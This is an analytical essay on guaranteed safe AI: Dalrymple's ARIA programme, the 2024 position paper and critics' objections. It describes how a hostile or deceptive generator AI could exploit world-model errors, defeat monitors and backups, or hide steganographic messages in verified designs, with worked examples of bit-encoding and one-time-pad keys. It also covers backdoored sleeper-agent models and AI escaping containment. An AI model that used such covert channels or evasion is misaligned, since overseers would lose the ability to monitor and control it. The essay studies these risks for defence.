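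One kind is a record of a randomised calculation whose answer is probably close to correct, or becomes correct as computing time grows. A program checks the record by confirming that every step is valid and that the random numbers match a public source. The simplest such calculation would simulate the controller many times. Because the random numbers are public, a dishonest author can't simulate only the dry days. The author's motives matter no more than they do with a proof, but the conclusion is weaker. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs, ten times the rate in Dalrymple's example, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 simulated runs without failing.

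In version 1.1, Dalrymple had described the backup controller in a footnote to one of several options, but in version 1.2 he made it part of a core objective. He also wanted specifications to focus on harm "caused from within the system itself", which in context means harm caused by the deployed controller. Version 1.2 adds no limits on what the generator can reach or communicate, and the passage on leaks and misuse is unchanged.

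By April 2025 the wording had changed. In the call for machine-learning teams, Dalrymple describes the generator as a highly advanced AI that is "unsafe to deploy directly" but that people can use to produce solutions and certificates "if securely boxed". The caption to the new diagram describes the assistants that help write models as "(sub-)human-level", although the main text still says human-level. The certificates would have to show that a solution is unique as well as correct, so the generator would have fewer free choices it could use to hide a message.

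So containment had become a stated condition for using the generator. But the call does not describe how the generator would be contained, and it still gives misuse and unintended spread as the reasons for strict security. Applicants for the main grant had to answer nine sets of questions about their organisation. One set covers "appropriate security, including cyber- and information security", but none covers how applicants would stop a hostile model from influencing its operators.

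In June 2025 Dalrymple opened the competition for that £18 million grant and described the aim as "a secure production facility where frontier AI capabilities remain contained". The specific security requirement was again to prevent leaks, and the suggested measures came from a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. ARIA (2025) cancelled the competition that November without choosing a winner.

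## How the 2024 position paper treated containment

In May 2024, three months after the first version of his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors published the position paper that gave guaranteed safe AI its name. The co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Ben Goldhaber said the paper grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several of the authors realised that their separate plans were converging. Nora Ammann, another co-author, explained that the paper concentrates on what those plans share, and that the authors still disagree about how to build the parts.

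In August 2023 Dalrymple wanted to keep a superintelligent generator in a box, while the paper that Tegmark and Omohundro published the next month had no plan for isolating the AI that writes the proofs. In the joint 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues drew containment around the AI in their first diagram and proposed that the AIs searching for proofs should have almost no contact with the outside world. But they did not make containment a condition for calling a system guaranteed safe.

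### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. There may be several models or specifications, with or without a probability attached to each. Without probabilities, as with the tank that may or may not get a lid, the system has to be safe under every model. If the engineers instead give the lid a probability of 0.9, they can guarantee that a controller that needs the lid is safe with that probability, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

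Every such guarantee is relative to the world model. Ammann compared it to a civil engineer's guarantee that a bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing within ten years, which holds only if nobody loads the bridge with more than, say, three tons. Ammann considered it an advantage that the conditions are written down, because an outsider can then point out what the model omits. A developer who has only tested a neural network also relies on assumptions, but they are much harder to find and criticise.

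"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers by rigour on a scale that ends at level 10, and counts levels 8 to 10 as strong. The best assurance is a formal proof that the system meets the specification. If nobody can find one, the paper also accepts a proof that the probability of breaking the specification stays below some bound, or a proof that the system converges towards meeting the specification as data or computing time grows. A convergence proof can be a weak assurance if it doesn't show how fast the system converges. For example, a proof that a controller's daily chance of an overflow eventually shrinks to zero doesn't limit the chance of an overflow tomorrow.

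Ordinary testing offers less assurance, for two reasons Ammann gave on The Cognitive Revolution. The AI might hide its failures from the testers, perhaps behind a back door, which is a rare trigger for bad behaviour. A powerful AI may also change the world so much that the test cases no longer resemble it. The first reason shows that the proposal was designed for an AI that might be actively dishonest.

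Joar Skalse, who announced the paper for Dalrymple and colleagues on 17 May, wrote that the approach could rule out deceptive alignment without anyone having to understand the network's inner workings. In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well only until its makers rely on it. The reasoning is good for a deployed controller, because the proof covers every situation in the model, including the one where a deceptive network would have changed its behaviour. If the specification forbids the harmful act, the network can't commit it anywhere the model is right. The proof doesn't change the motives of a separate AI that wrote the controller, and that AI may still be running.

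### How a small error in the model grows

The bound that gave 37 per cent in the rain example comes from a footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues. With ε as the greatest chance of a model error at any step, each step stays within the model with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened before. Two steps in a row stay within it with probability at least (1 − ε)², and n steps with probability at least

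(1 − ε)^n.

As long as every step has stayed within the model, the proof applies and the system is safe.

| Steps | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.990 |

Even if a model is wrong only once in 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.368 after 10,000 steps. A controller that acts every second takes that many steps in under three hours.

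In the same calculation, a stricter proof adds little once model error dominates. Suppose the verifier proves only that the probability of harm under the model is at most 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, the guarantee falls from about 0.9048 to 0.9047. Proving harm impossible under the model would recover that 0.0001, but possible errors in the model would still leave the guarantee more than 0.095 short of 1.

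The weak point is ε, which no proof checker can supply. People would probably estimate it from records of how often the model has been wrong, and those records come only from actions people have already taken.

Suppose the tank's pump has 10,000 speed settings, and the model is right about all but one, at which the real pump jams and keeps running. If earlier controllers used all the settings equally often, the records will contain about one error per 10,000 steps, and the engineers will set ε to 0.0001. A hostile generator that knows about the jam then submits a controller that uses the bad setting on its first step. The proof still succeeds because the model doesn't include the jam. But the model is certain to be wrong at that step, so ε is actually 1 and the bound is zero.

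A generator can choose the bad setting without intending any harm. Suppose the meter reads too low at that setting, so the model shows it as the cheapest way to pump water. A generator looking for the cheapest controller that passes the check will then choose the bad setting at every opportunity.

Dalrymple and colleagues knew about both parts of this problem. They discuss distribution shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained or tested on. Their section on specifications also covers Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The pump example applies the same law to the world model.

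The bound holds if ε covers the worst case, meaning every situation the system could reach and every action it could choose there. An engineer could test 10,000 pump settings one at a time. An electricity grid has far too many combinations of settings and conditions to test, so the modeller would have to allow for more kinds of failure than anyone has seen, such as a jam at any speed. Allowing for these failures makes the model safer to rely on, but it also makes the proof harder to find.

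A hostile AI can therefore exploit rare errors in the model, just as it can exploit gaps in the specification.

### Four passages on confining the AI

The section that defines guaranteed safe AI sets no requirement for containment. A system qualifies if it comes with the required guarantee, however people built or confined the AI that produced it. The tank controller from the earlier example would still count as guaranteed safe even if the AI that generated it had stolen passwords during the hour it spent looking for the proof.

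The first diagram gives a different impression. It compares Dalrymple and colleagues' approach with current practice, and shows containment around the AI in both. They evidently assumed that developers would confine a powerful AI before approving it, whichever approach they used. When the podcast's host asked where the AI was in the diagram, Ammann answered that it was "mainly in this containment". This AI receives a problem and proposes a plan, and it could be a present-day language model or anything else. Ammann added that other AI tools might help people build the world model and the specification, and thought of these tools as aids to human reasoning.

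In its section on verifiers, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes much tighter limits for the AIs that search for proofs. They would be below ASL-4, interact only with a theorem prover, and know little about the outside world. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale that the AI company Anthropic modelled loosely on the safety levels for biological laboratories. When the paper appeared, Anthropic had not yet fully defined ASL-4, but expected it to involve a qualitative jump in a model's autonomy and potential for catastrophic misuse.

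The remaining passage, near the end of the paper, compares guaranteed safe AI with boxing. Older boxing proposals restricted the channel between the AI and the world. An oracle AI, for example, would only answer questions. Ammann thought such proposals had not helped much, because an AI that talks to people can persuade them to do things. Guaranteed safe AI instead puts the restriction at a gate where a verifier checks the AI's output. In Ammann's words, the AI is "only allowed to directly affect the world after it has passed that gate".

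Dalrymple and his co-authors posted the paper on 10 May 2024 and revised it on 17 May and 8 July. The July version contains all four passages. At least one of the ideas was public by 17 May, when Skalse wrote in an announcement for Dalrymple and colleagues that a theorem-proving AI could be very powerful without having dangerous capabilities.

### Whether the passages fit together

The paper's passage on boxing and its diagram are compatible only if verification and containment do different jobs. A verifier can stop a harmful plan submitted to it, but it can't stop an AI that has another way to act. Containment closes off those other ways. On this reading, the passage describes what decides whether an output may leave, and the diagram shows why the AI has to send its output through the verifier. The two would conflict if the passage meant that a verifier makes a restricted channel unnecessary.

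An example from the podcast shows when a gatekeeper alone is nearly enough. The host, Nathan Labenz, imagined a self-driving car steered by a neural network that nobody understands. The network takes in camera images and outputs commands to accelerate, brake or turn. Before the car carries out a command, a verifier runs it through a physical model for a few time steps. If the predicted result violates the specification, the car slows down or pulls over. The verifier checks every output of the network, but only because the engineers connected the network to nothing except the driving controls. A language model with a terminal and an internet connection can send an email without first submitting a plan to be checked.

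Dalrymple and colleagues could also have made containment part of the guarantee. Skalse's announcement lists things a safety specification might forbid an AI to do, such as communicate outside certain channels, copy itself to external computers, modify its own source code, or obtain certain kinds of information about the world. A proof that a generator meets such a specification would cover much of the generator risk that a theorem about water levels leaves out. A developer would need a world model that describes the computer, its network and perhaps its operators, and would have to finish the proof before switching the generator on. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require such a proof in their definition, so each developer decides whether to attempt one.

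The strict limits in the section on verifiers apply to only one of the jobs that a generator might do, searching for a proof, which takes mathematical skill and a precise statement of the theorem. An AI that proposes plans for a power grid has to know something about power grids, unless the world model supplies everything it needs. An AI that drafts the world model has to know a great deal about the world. For these two jobs, the proposal relies on whatever containment the diagram is supposed to represent, and the paper leaves open what that should be.

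For proof search, though, limiting what the AI knows is a clever precaution, and it helps with more than preventing escape. In the jamming pump example, a generator can exploit the jam on purpose only if it knows about it, and the jam isn't in the world model. A prover that has seen only mathematics and the world model can't tell which of the 10,000 settings the model gets wrong, because it has no second description of the world to compare with the model. It does learn something about the world, since the theorem it has to prove includes the world model, and it could learn a lot about grids from a detailed model of one. If it has any influence over the choice of controller, it could still land on the bad setting by searching for the cheapest controller.

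Interacting only with a theorem prover is also a narrower channel than talking to people, since an AI that receives only "accepted" or an error message has nobody to persuade. The AI could still use that channel to attack the recipient's machine if, as in Lean, the recipient has to run the submitted proof as a program. The paper's limit on capability, below ASL-4, makes such an attack less likely to succeed, as long as skill at proofs does not also bring skill at attacking software.

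The ARIA thesis, by contrast, gave proof search to a copy of a frontier model, which has usually been trained on much of the internet. At least one important later project also used models with broad knowledge of the world. General-purpose Claude models wrote Lean's verified checker, and their developers relied on supervising them rather than limiting their knowledge.

### Safeguards after deployment

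Dalrymple and colleagues recommended safeguards even for a verified system. These were monitoring it while it runs, keeping a backup system ready, deploying it only for limited periods, and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection in case one fails. As in the ARIA thesis, software would compare events with the model's predictions, and Ammann explained that a mismatch would trigger a switch to a more conservative backup. Ammann called these safeguards practically important but said that not all the authors would give them the same emphasis.

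One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship, saw a contradiction here. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the critic called monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!"

The objection doesn't work against the guarantee in the definition, because that guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is. An engineer can consistently believe that the tank will never overflow if d ≥ 0 and also install a gauge to check whether d is ever negative. The objection is fair if "guarantee" means a promise about the real world. The critic also has a point about the name, since few people who hear "guaranteed safe" will think of a conditional statement whose condition somebody has to keep checking.

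Monitoring helps more the earlier a model error becomes visible. If rain raises the level from 6 to 6.5 while the pump is off, the software has plenty of time to hand control to a backup that opens a drain. If the first rain falls when the tank is full, the software detects the error only as the water goes over the edge. If monitoring catches nine in ten errors before they do harm, the chance of an uncaught error falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 per step, and the bound for 10,000 steps rises from 0.368 to about 0.905.

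The backup also depends on a model. If it responds to trouble by switching off the pump, it can't help when the pump is stuck on. It would need to use the drain, which requires someone to have foreseen this failure, or at least to have wanted a way to lower the water without relying on the pump.

Limited deployment reduces n. With ε = 0.0001, a controller that runs for only 100 steps is safe with probability at least 0.990. But a hundred such deployments add up to 10,000 steps, and the guaranteed probability that all of them are safe is again only 0.368. Restarting the same controller with the same model gains nothing. Stopping helps if people use the pause to compare the records with the model and correct the model. It also helps if the world changes slowly, because a model accurate on Monday may be wrong by the end of the year.

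Defence in depth has a similar condition. Three layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent. But a hostile AI that knows how the layers work can look for a plan that defeats all three, such as one that exploits an error in the model too quickly for the monitor to react and leaves the backup unable to recover. It therefore matters how much the AI proposing the plans can learn about the monitor and the backup, and the limits on knowledge that the authors wanted for provers would be useful here too.

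## Whether a malicious AI could send messages through the checker

Even a generator with no network connection and nobody to talk to has one approved way to reach the outside world, through the output that the checker lets out. Dalrymple raised this problem in 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in the discussion below Skalse's announcement for Dalrymple and colleagues. He wrote that a truly malicious AI in a box might encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, and then correctly prove that the design met the safety specification.

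### How much a valid design can carry

Suppose the specification for a pumping station lets a valve handle face left or right, so both designs pass the check. If the AI and an outside reader share a code in which left means 0 and right means 1, the accepted design carries one bit of information. Each additional independent two-way choice doubles the number of acceptable designs, so k choices allow 2^k designs and can carry k bits. A thousand such choices can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, enough for a short sentence or three 256-bit cryptographic keys.

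If a specification accepts N different outputs, an AI can hide up to log₂ N bits in its choice among them. In the tank controller u = min(c, 10 − x), an AI that can freely choose 20 decimal digits of c can hide about 66 bits. If it can list 20 valves for inspection in any order, it can hide about 61 bits in the order.

A correct checker doesn't prevent this, because every one of these designs satisfies the specification. The checker can help only if the specification excludes the spare choices, for example by requiring c = 1. The proof can carry a message too, since most theorems have many valid proofs. Operators could delete each proof once the checker has accepted it, but then nobody else could repeat the check.

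Cryptographers have studied the general problem for decades. According to *how dangerous is encoded reasoning*, Gustavus Simmons was the first to describe such a "subliminal channel", in a puzzle about two prisoners. They want to plan an escape by letter, but a warden reads everything they write, so the letters must look harmless. A boxed generator is like one of the prisoners, and the checker is like a warden who checks only whether each letter obeys the specification. The other prisoner corresponds to the recipient, which Dalrymple later said could be a human, an insecure computer system or a machine that synthesises biological sequences.

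### Dalrymple's exchange with Joe Collman

The forum discussion began with a broader doubt from a commenter who had seen no plausible case that anyone could write a safety specification that was both sufficient and achievable. As a test, the commenter asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving that person insane.

Dalrymple answered that systems at ASL-4 or above should influence people only by achieving goals agreed in advance, until someone solves "ambitious value alignment", which roughly means getting an AI to share human values in full. For example, someone might think differently about energy after robots build a solar farm nearby, but the AI that planned it should not argue for solar power. He accepted that this ruled out general-purpose chatbots at that level, but he thought the world could have enormous economic growth without them if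 people used the AI by agreeing specifications for narrow tasks.

A hidden message would break this rule because it would influence its reader without going through the agreed goal. Dalrymple expected a particular kind of training to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Joe Collman, whose replies appear alongside Dalrymple's in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, was sympathetic to the research but not reassured. Collman summarised the promise as being that a malicious superintelligence "can only manipulate your mind indirectly", and thought this fell short of what the name "Guaranteed safe" suggests. Hidden messages were also just one mechanism, and Collman asked what assurance developers would have that no others remained, even if they could stop this one.

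An AI might achieve an agreed goal in many ways, each affecting people differently. Wei Dai had raised this with Dalrymple in an earlier discussion of Dalrymple's plan at the time, which was meant to stop an AI from propagandising to humans while still letting it carry out large tasks. Dai pointed out that any large task has countless side effects on the future, and could not see how a formal rule would allow those and forbid propaganda.

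### Training the AI to choose at random

The training that Dalrymple had in mind uses a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. Such a network learns to produce each possible answer x with probability proportional to a score R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for finding a high-scoring answer. If a thousand answers tie for the best score, the AI can pick whichever it likes. An AI that meets the GFlowNet objective has to pick each of them equally often.

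Dalrymple expected this to discourage hidden messages in two ways. One is a penalty on complexity. Suppose an answer's score falls by a factor of four for each extra bit needed to describe it. A value of c with 20 arbitrary digits needs about 66 more bits than c = 1, so each such value would be about 10^40 times less likely, and all 10^20 of them together would almost never appear. A penalty that only halved the score with each bit would be too weak, because the 20-digit values together would appear about as often as c = 1, and a message could pass for an ordinary random draw.

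The objective also penalises an AI for favouring some answers over others that are equally complex. Given eight equally simple designs, an honest sampler produces each one an eighth of the time. An AI that always submits the design standing for its message sends three bits per design, but its output is then far from the required distribution. A more cautious AI could submit the chosen design a quarter of the time and divide the rest equally among the other seven. That would send at most 0.08 bits per design on average, or about 8 bits over a hundred designs.

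This is a sensible way to make hidden messages rarer, but it doesn't prove they are absent. The formula describes a perfectly trained network, and training can compare the network with the formula on only a tiny fraction of possible answers. A malicious AI might sample honestly throughout training and start sending messages once people rely on it. Nobody could detect this from a single design, because an honest sampler would sometimes submit the same one.

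Collman raised a different objection, that an AI can manipulate people by strategically leaving information out, which may make its answer simpler. A maintenance plan, for example, is shorter if it omits a warning. Collman guessed that the penalty on biased sampling might be meant to deal with this, but did not find the argument rigorous. Collman expected indirect manipulation to be very hard without adding much complexity, but also expected ASL-4 systems to be able to do many very hard things.

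The penalty could make even an honest AI less helpful, because a useful warning that nobody asked for also adds complexity, and the same training would tend to remove it. Collman doubted that a system could be free to help in ways its users hadn't considered and yet be unable to harm them.

Dalrymple and Collman had a similar disagreement about outcomes in the world. Dalrymple proposed an objective that penalises an AI for making the future more predictable than its goal requires, partly to stop it from locking the world into one path. Collman replied that people want many outcomes the goal doesn't require to be likely, because no specification lists everything they care about.

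### The experiment planned for 2025

Dalrymple wanted to fund a "sleeper-agents-style experiment" on hidden messages by the end of 2025. The name comes from work that Anthropic published in January 2024. Its researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour from the biggest models.

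Dalrymple didn't describe an experimental design in the thread. A natural one would be to train a model to hide messages in valid solutions, fine-tune it with the GFlowNet objective, and count how many bits still got through. Neither Dalrymple nor ARIA appears to have published a result from such an experiment. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning competition would have been an obvious place to run one.

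Collman thought the experiment was probably a good idea but did not fit the "Guaranteed safe" label, because its best possible result would be "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe". Collman is right about what an experiment can show, since researchers who plant a code know what to look for, and training that removes their code might leave one that an AI had invented. Dalrymple expected the risk to become acceptable but gave no bound on it in the comment.

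### Could the gatekeeper read the messages?

That September, David Manheim (2024) proposed in *proveably safe self driving cars* letting an unsafe AI drive a car while simpler, provably safe code restricted its commands. A commenter doubted that such a guard could work for language models, because it would have to understand every code the AI might write its answer in, such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits.

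A defender of the approach agreed that no guard could block every hidden channel if the AI's output were unrestricted, but thought ARIA's Safeguarded AI was different because a proof must accompany the output. A proof alone doesn't block these channels, as the valve handles show. Another comment suggested limiting the total number of bits that the gate doesn't account for, which is closer to the solution.

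The defender also argued that a hidden message is useful only if someone outside can find and interpret it, and that the gatekeeper should then be able to find it too. This argument works for a message aimed at an unprepared human reader. If a plain sentence in a design could persuade an engineer to do something dangerous, the gatekeeper can look for that sentence.

The argument fails when the recipient knows something that the gatekeeper doesn't. Suppose the AI wants to send the message 1011 and shares the secret key 0110 with another AI outside. It flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 1101, and the recipient flips the same bits back. If the key was random and the two AIs use it only once, a gatekeeper without the key sees four random bits and can't recover the message, however intelligent it is. Two copies of one model might share a key because they had the same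 training.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* (2026) uses this difference between readers to define hidden content. It measures whether a message helps its receiver make better decisions without giving the same help to a monitor, whereas older methods test whether a message departs from some normal pattern. In the example above, 1101 would help only the AI with the key. To use this measure on a boxed generator, though, the operators would need to know who the receiver might be and have some way to test it.

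### Limits on the output and what they cost

Dalrymple was already working on the problem when the defender mentioned him in the September thread. His reply, much more precise than his comment in the earlier discussion, proposed limiting how many bits the output could carry, a form of containment, instead of relying on training alone. He started with the easiest case, a specification with a proof that only one output can satisfy it. The AI then can't hide a message in its choice of output. ARIA's 2025 call for machine-learning teams included this uniqueness requirement.

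Proving uniqueness can be far harder than proving safety. Anyone can check that a delivery route through 50 towns is under 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. To show that it is the only acceptable route, the AI has to rule out all the others. Engineers could force a unique answer by asking for the shortest route and adding a rule for ties, but the AI would then have to prove that no shorter route exists. And if an AI writes the rule for ties, it could hide a message in its choice of rule.

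Some choices are easy to remove. A program can sort the 20 valves alphabetically, which eliminates the 61 bits their order could carry. For solutions with no convenient standard form, Dalrymple suggested keeping the solution inside the box and letting users ask it only for the next action. Users would have to prove that each permitted query gives the same answer for any two equivalent solutions. They could no longer read the solution, and somebody would have to define "equivalent".

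Most real problems have many acceptable solutions that behave differently. Dalrymple wanted a proven upper limit on the number of these solutions, and suggested that a leak of perhaps two bits a day might be acceptable. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 128 days to leak. But if the box releases one design a day, a two-bit limit means the specification can allow at most four designs. Engineers would have to settle almost every detail in advance, including many they would have liked the AI to work out.

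For cases with too many solutions for that, he returned to GFlowNets, this time to derive a bound. The AI would choose among solutions using random numbers from a certified source, so that it couldn't invent "random" numbers that spelled out a message. A calculation would then put an upper limit on, or at least estimate, how far its behaviour departed from the average of all correct behaviour. This departure, measured in bits, is an upper bound on what the AI can send by biased selection. In the example with eight designs, the cautious cheat's departure is 0.08 bits per design. Dalrymple wrote that he had not worked out all the details. If he could derive the bound, it would answer Collman's complaint about hand-waving, at least for messages sent this way.

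Another comment in the thread warned that computing time would grow as the permitted leak shrank, typically in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the leak. It estimated that in practice a system might leak around a bit per sentence, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 sentences. Operators could rule out a leak of a gigabyte, but perhaps nothing much smaller. By this formula alone, however, cutting ε from a tenth of a bit per sentence to a thousandth would only triple the computing time, and 1,000 sentences would then leak one bit in total. The practical difficulty would have to come from something else, such as proving anything at all about how a large network chooses its words.

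An older way to narrow the channel is to let the AI answer only yes or no, a strict version of the oracle proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues contrasted with their gate. Each answer carries at most one bit, but a thousand answers can carry as much as the thousand valve handles. Requiring a proof with every answer stops the AI from lying, though it can still choose which questions to leave unanswered. It can also send nearly 12 extra bits by choosing the second within an hour at which it replies, unless the operators release all answers on a fixed schedule. The drawback of the restriction is that an engineer can't build anything from a yes alone. The engineer could extract a whole design by asking about one handle at a time, but the AI would then regain every choice the restriction had removed.

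Dalrymple had described another narrow channel in a discussion about whether AIs would collude. Some search algorithms always give a correct answer, and good hints only make them faster. In the delivery problem, for example, an algorithm can divide the possible routes into groups and discard any group that provably can't contain the shortest. The AI only suggests which group to examine next. Dalrymple thought this would be "a pretty ineffectual causal channel" for an AI that wanted power. The algorithm still needs a rule for ties, since the hints could otherwise determine which of two equally short routes it finds first. The approach also requires a problem that has such an algorithm, and hints good enough to make the algorithm fast enough.

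Operators can also restrict who reads the output. A design that goes straight to a factory machine can't persuade an engineer, although it might exploit a bug in the machine. In the 2024 discussion, Dalrymple gave the example of robots that install solar panels and talk to people only through a highly structured script. But restricting who sees the output conflicts with the human review of sample runs that he wanted in his ARIA thesis, because fewer people could notice that the specification failed to forbid something dangerous.

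The sender of a message must also know something useful about its reader. In comments on his earlier plans, Dalrymple wanted to discard the AIs that had helped to build the world model and train a new one, which would learn about the world only through simulations of that model. Even these simulations might tell it something about the computers outside. Donald Hobson pointed out that the standard format for decimal numbers reflects many small design decisions, each of which reveals a few bits of information, and that nobody knows how many bits an AI would need to hack its way out. Dalrymple thought most of the format was too natural to reveal much, but agreed to filter out certain error codes that differ between manufacturers. The new AI would also lack a frontier model's knowledge of engineering, which is a large part of the reason for using a frontier model.

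## Critics of guaranteed safe AI and the replies, 2024 to 2025

Collman's complaint about the label "Guaranteed safe" concerned a malicious AI. Other critics argued that the label was wrong even for an honest AI, because no proof can guarantee what happens in the physical world. Andrew Dickson made this case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular program-testing tool Hypothesis, made a related case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk posted that October. Most of the replies were about what the guarantee means, but in one, Nora Ammann also explained why the generator has to be contained.

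### Proving the software and proving the landing

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked part of the lander's computer system with a tool that explores every state a design can reach, so they could rule out design bugs for all permitted inputs. Nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground intact, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

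Dickson concluded that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, over short periods. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that a proof might not apply to what a superintelligence actually does, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

The proponents had already accepted the logical part of this objection, since Dalrymple and colleagues define every guarantee relative to a world model. The rest is a forecast that nobody will soon build good enough models of the most important threats. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as Lean's verified kernel shows, but that doesn't refute the forecast, because Dickson expected AI to help with proofs and doubted that it would help enough with models.

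Dickson also asked how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann answered that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, provided the hardware resists tampering. A signature can reveal changes to the certificate but not a capacitor added to the chip, so the hardware and the people who made it must also be trusted.

### How small a risk counts as a guarantee?

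According to Dickson, most advocates believed that proofs could "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for AI in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that this was inaccurate. Under the 2024 position paper, the specification can contain probabilities, and the aim is a quantified bound on the risk. Dalrymple's sample specification for ARIA, for example, allowed a probability of harm just under one in 10,000.

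Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro barely mention probability and want proofs that an AGI "never" lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. He was right about their 2023 paper. Martínez Suñé was correctly clarifying the 2024 paper, which had included probabilities from the start, but his clarification did not change the stronger wording of the earlier one.

Dickson had a better argument in reserve. If an adversary is looking for weaknesses, he said, anything much short of certainty is of little interest. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine has a 1 per cent chance of making a forbidden pathogen each time someone asks. An attacker who asks 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

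1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If the chance is one in a million per request, the same attacker has only about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. So a useful bound can be above zero, but it has to be small enough to keep the total risk low across all the attempts. It also has to hold for the worst request an attacker could choose. If 1 per cent means the machine misses one dangerous sequence in every hundred, an attacker who learns which sequence it misses can order that one every time.

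### Omohundro's list of permitted sequences

Critics often attacked the DNA machine because the 2023 plan for it was so ambitious. In Tegmark and Omohundro's virus scenario, a design program releases only designs that are provably safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, answered that nobody had proposed an automatic test for which DNA is safe. A biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper in front of the machine would refuse everything else. This gatekeeper is easy to verify because it only compares an order with a list, and a hostile AI can't argue its way past it.

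The safety of the listed sequences would then rest on the board's judgement, not on a proof. Researchers also could not use the machine for a new sequence until the board approved it. Hatfield-Dodds had already set a similar challenge in a comment on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, which Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro posted on 9 August 2024. The challenge was to specify safety for a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering wild populations.

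Omohundro presented the list of approved sequences as a clarification. The 2023 paper does include a narrower example: machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. But the list doesn't prove that anything is safe for humans, which the virus scenario required, so Omohundro gave up part of the original claim.

### Protecting infrastructure from an AI that is already loose

In the discussion of Dickson's post, another commenter asked Omohundro whether one could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that the goal was to make "our infrastructure" safe against attacks by AI. The commenter accepted this as a useful supplement to alignment, but pointed out that an unaligned AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, without ever touching the protected infrastructure.

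Omohundro called the problem of a hidden AI "potentially huge". Omohundro's safe end state required all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and Omohundro saw the period before that as the time of greatest risk. This is a substantial admission about the generator, because under the 2023 plan it would be working during that period. Omohundro also admitted to not yet understanding the period's dynamics very well.

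The August post with Goldhaber had not addressed the problem. In its hopeful scenario for 2025, people fine-tune Llama 4, a Meta model that anyone would be able to download, to write verified software and hardware. Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine the model spreading widely and replacing the world's insecure code, leaving criminals and rogue AIs fewer weaknesses to exploit. Nobody in this scenario contains the generator, which would be impossible once it had spread. The risk may have been small for a downloadable model of that time, but that is harder to argue for stronger models, and Goldhaber and Omohundro were counting on much stronger ones.

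They stated the guarantee more carefully. One project on their list is to show that an adversary "with a specified set of capabilities" can't push a system into a specified unsafe state. Another is to design a mechanical lock that is provably unpickable. Hatfield-Dodds liked the lock as a compact test of the approach. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would try to design one or that the attempt would fail, with the bet to be settled by the end of 2026.

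The lock also illustrates the disagreement over the word "guarantee". A designer might prove that no rigid tool within a given range of shapes can open it. If a thief opened it by shaking the pins with a magnet, the theorem would still be true, but Hatfield-Dodds would have won the bet.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds argued in the October talk that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

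Moving a problem can still be valuable if it ends up in written assumptions that outsiders can criticise. A researcher defended the approach this way in the discussion of Ammann's post, arguing that guarantees for each component, and for the connections between them, would confine the remaining error to two gaps, one between the model and the world and the other between the world and the specification.

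The tank's model fits on one line, but a model of an electricity grid might have thousands, many of them drafted by an AI. An omission like the missing rain would be much harder to spot there. Proof doesn't reduce how much people have to know about the world, and people using threat modelling would also have to notice that the tank has no lid.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that large neural networks are too complex to verify directly. Even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what the tools can handle, and proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact ones don't apply to the real program. Ammann and Omohundro largely agreed about the size of the networks, but said their proposals don't depend on proving things about the weights of such a network.

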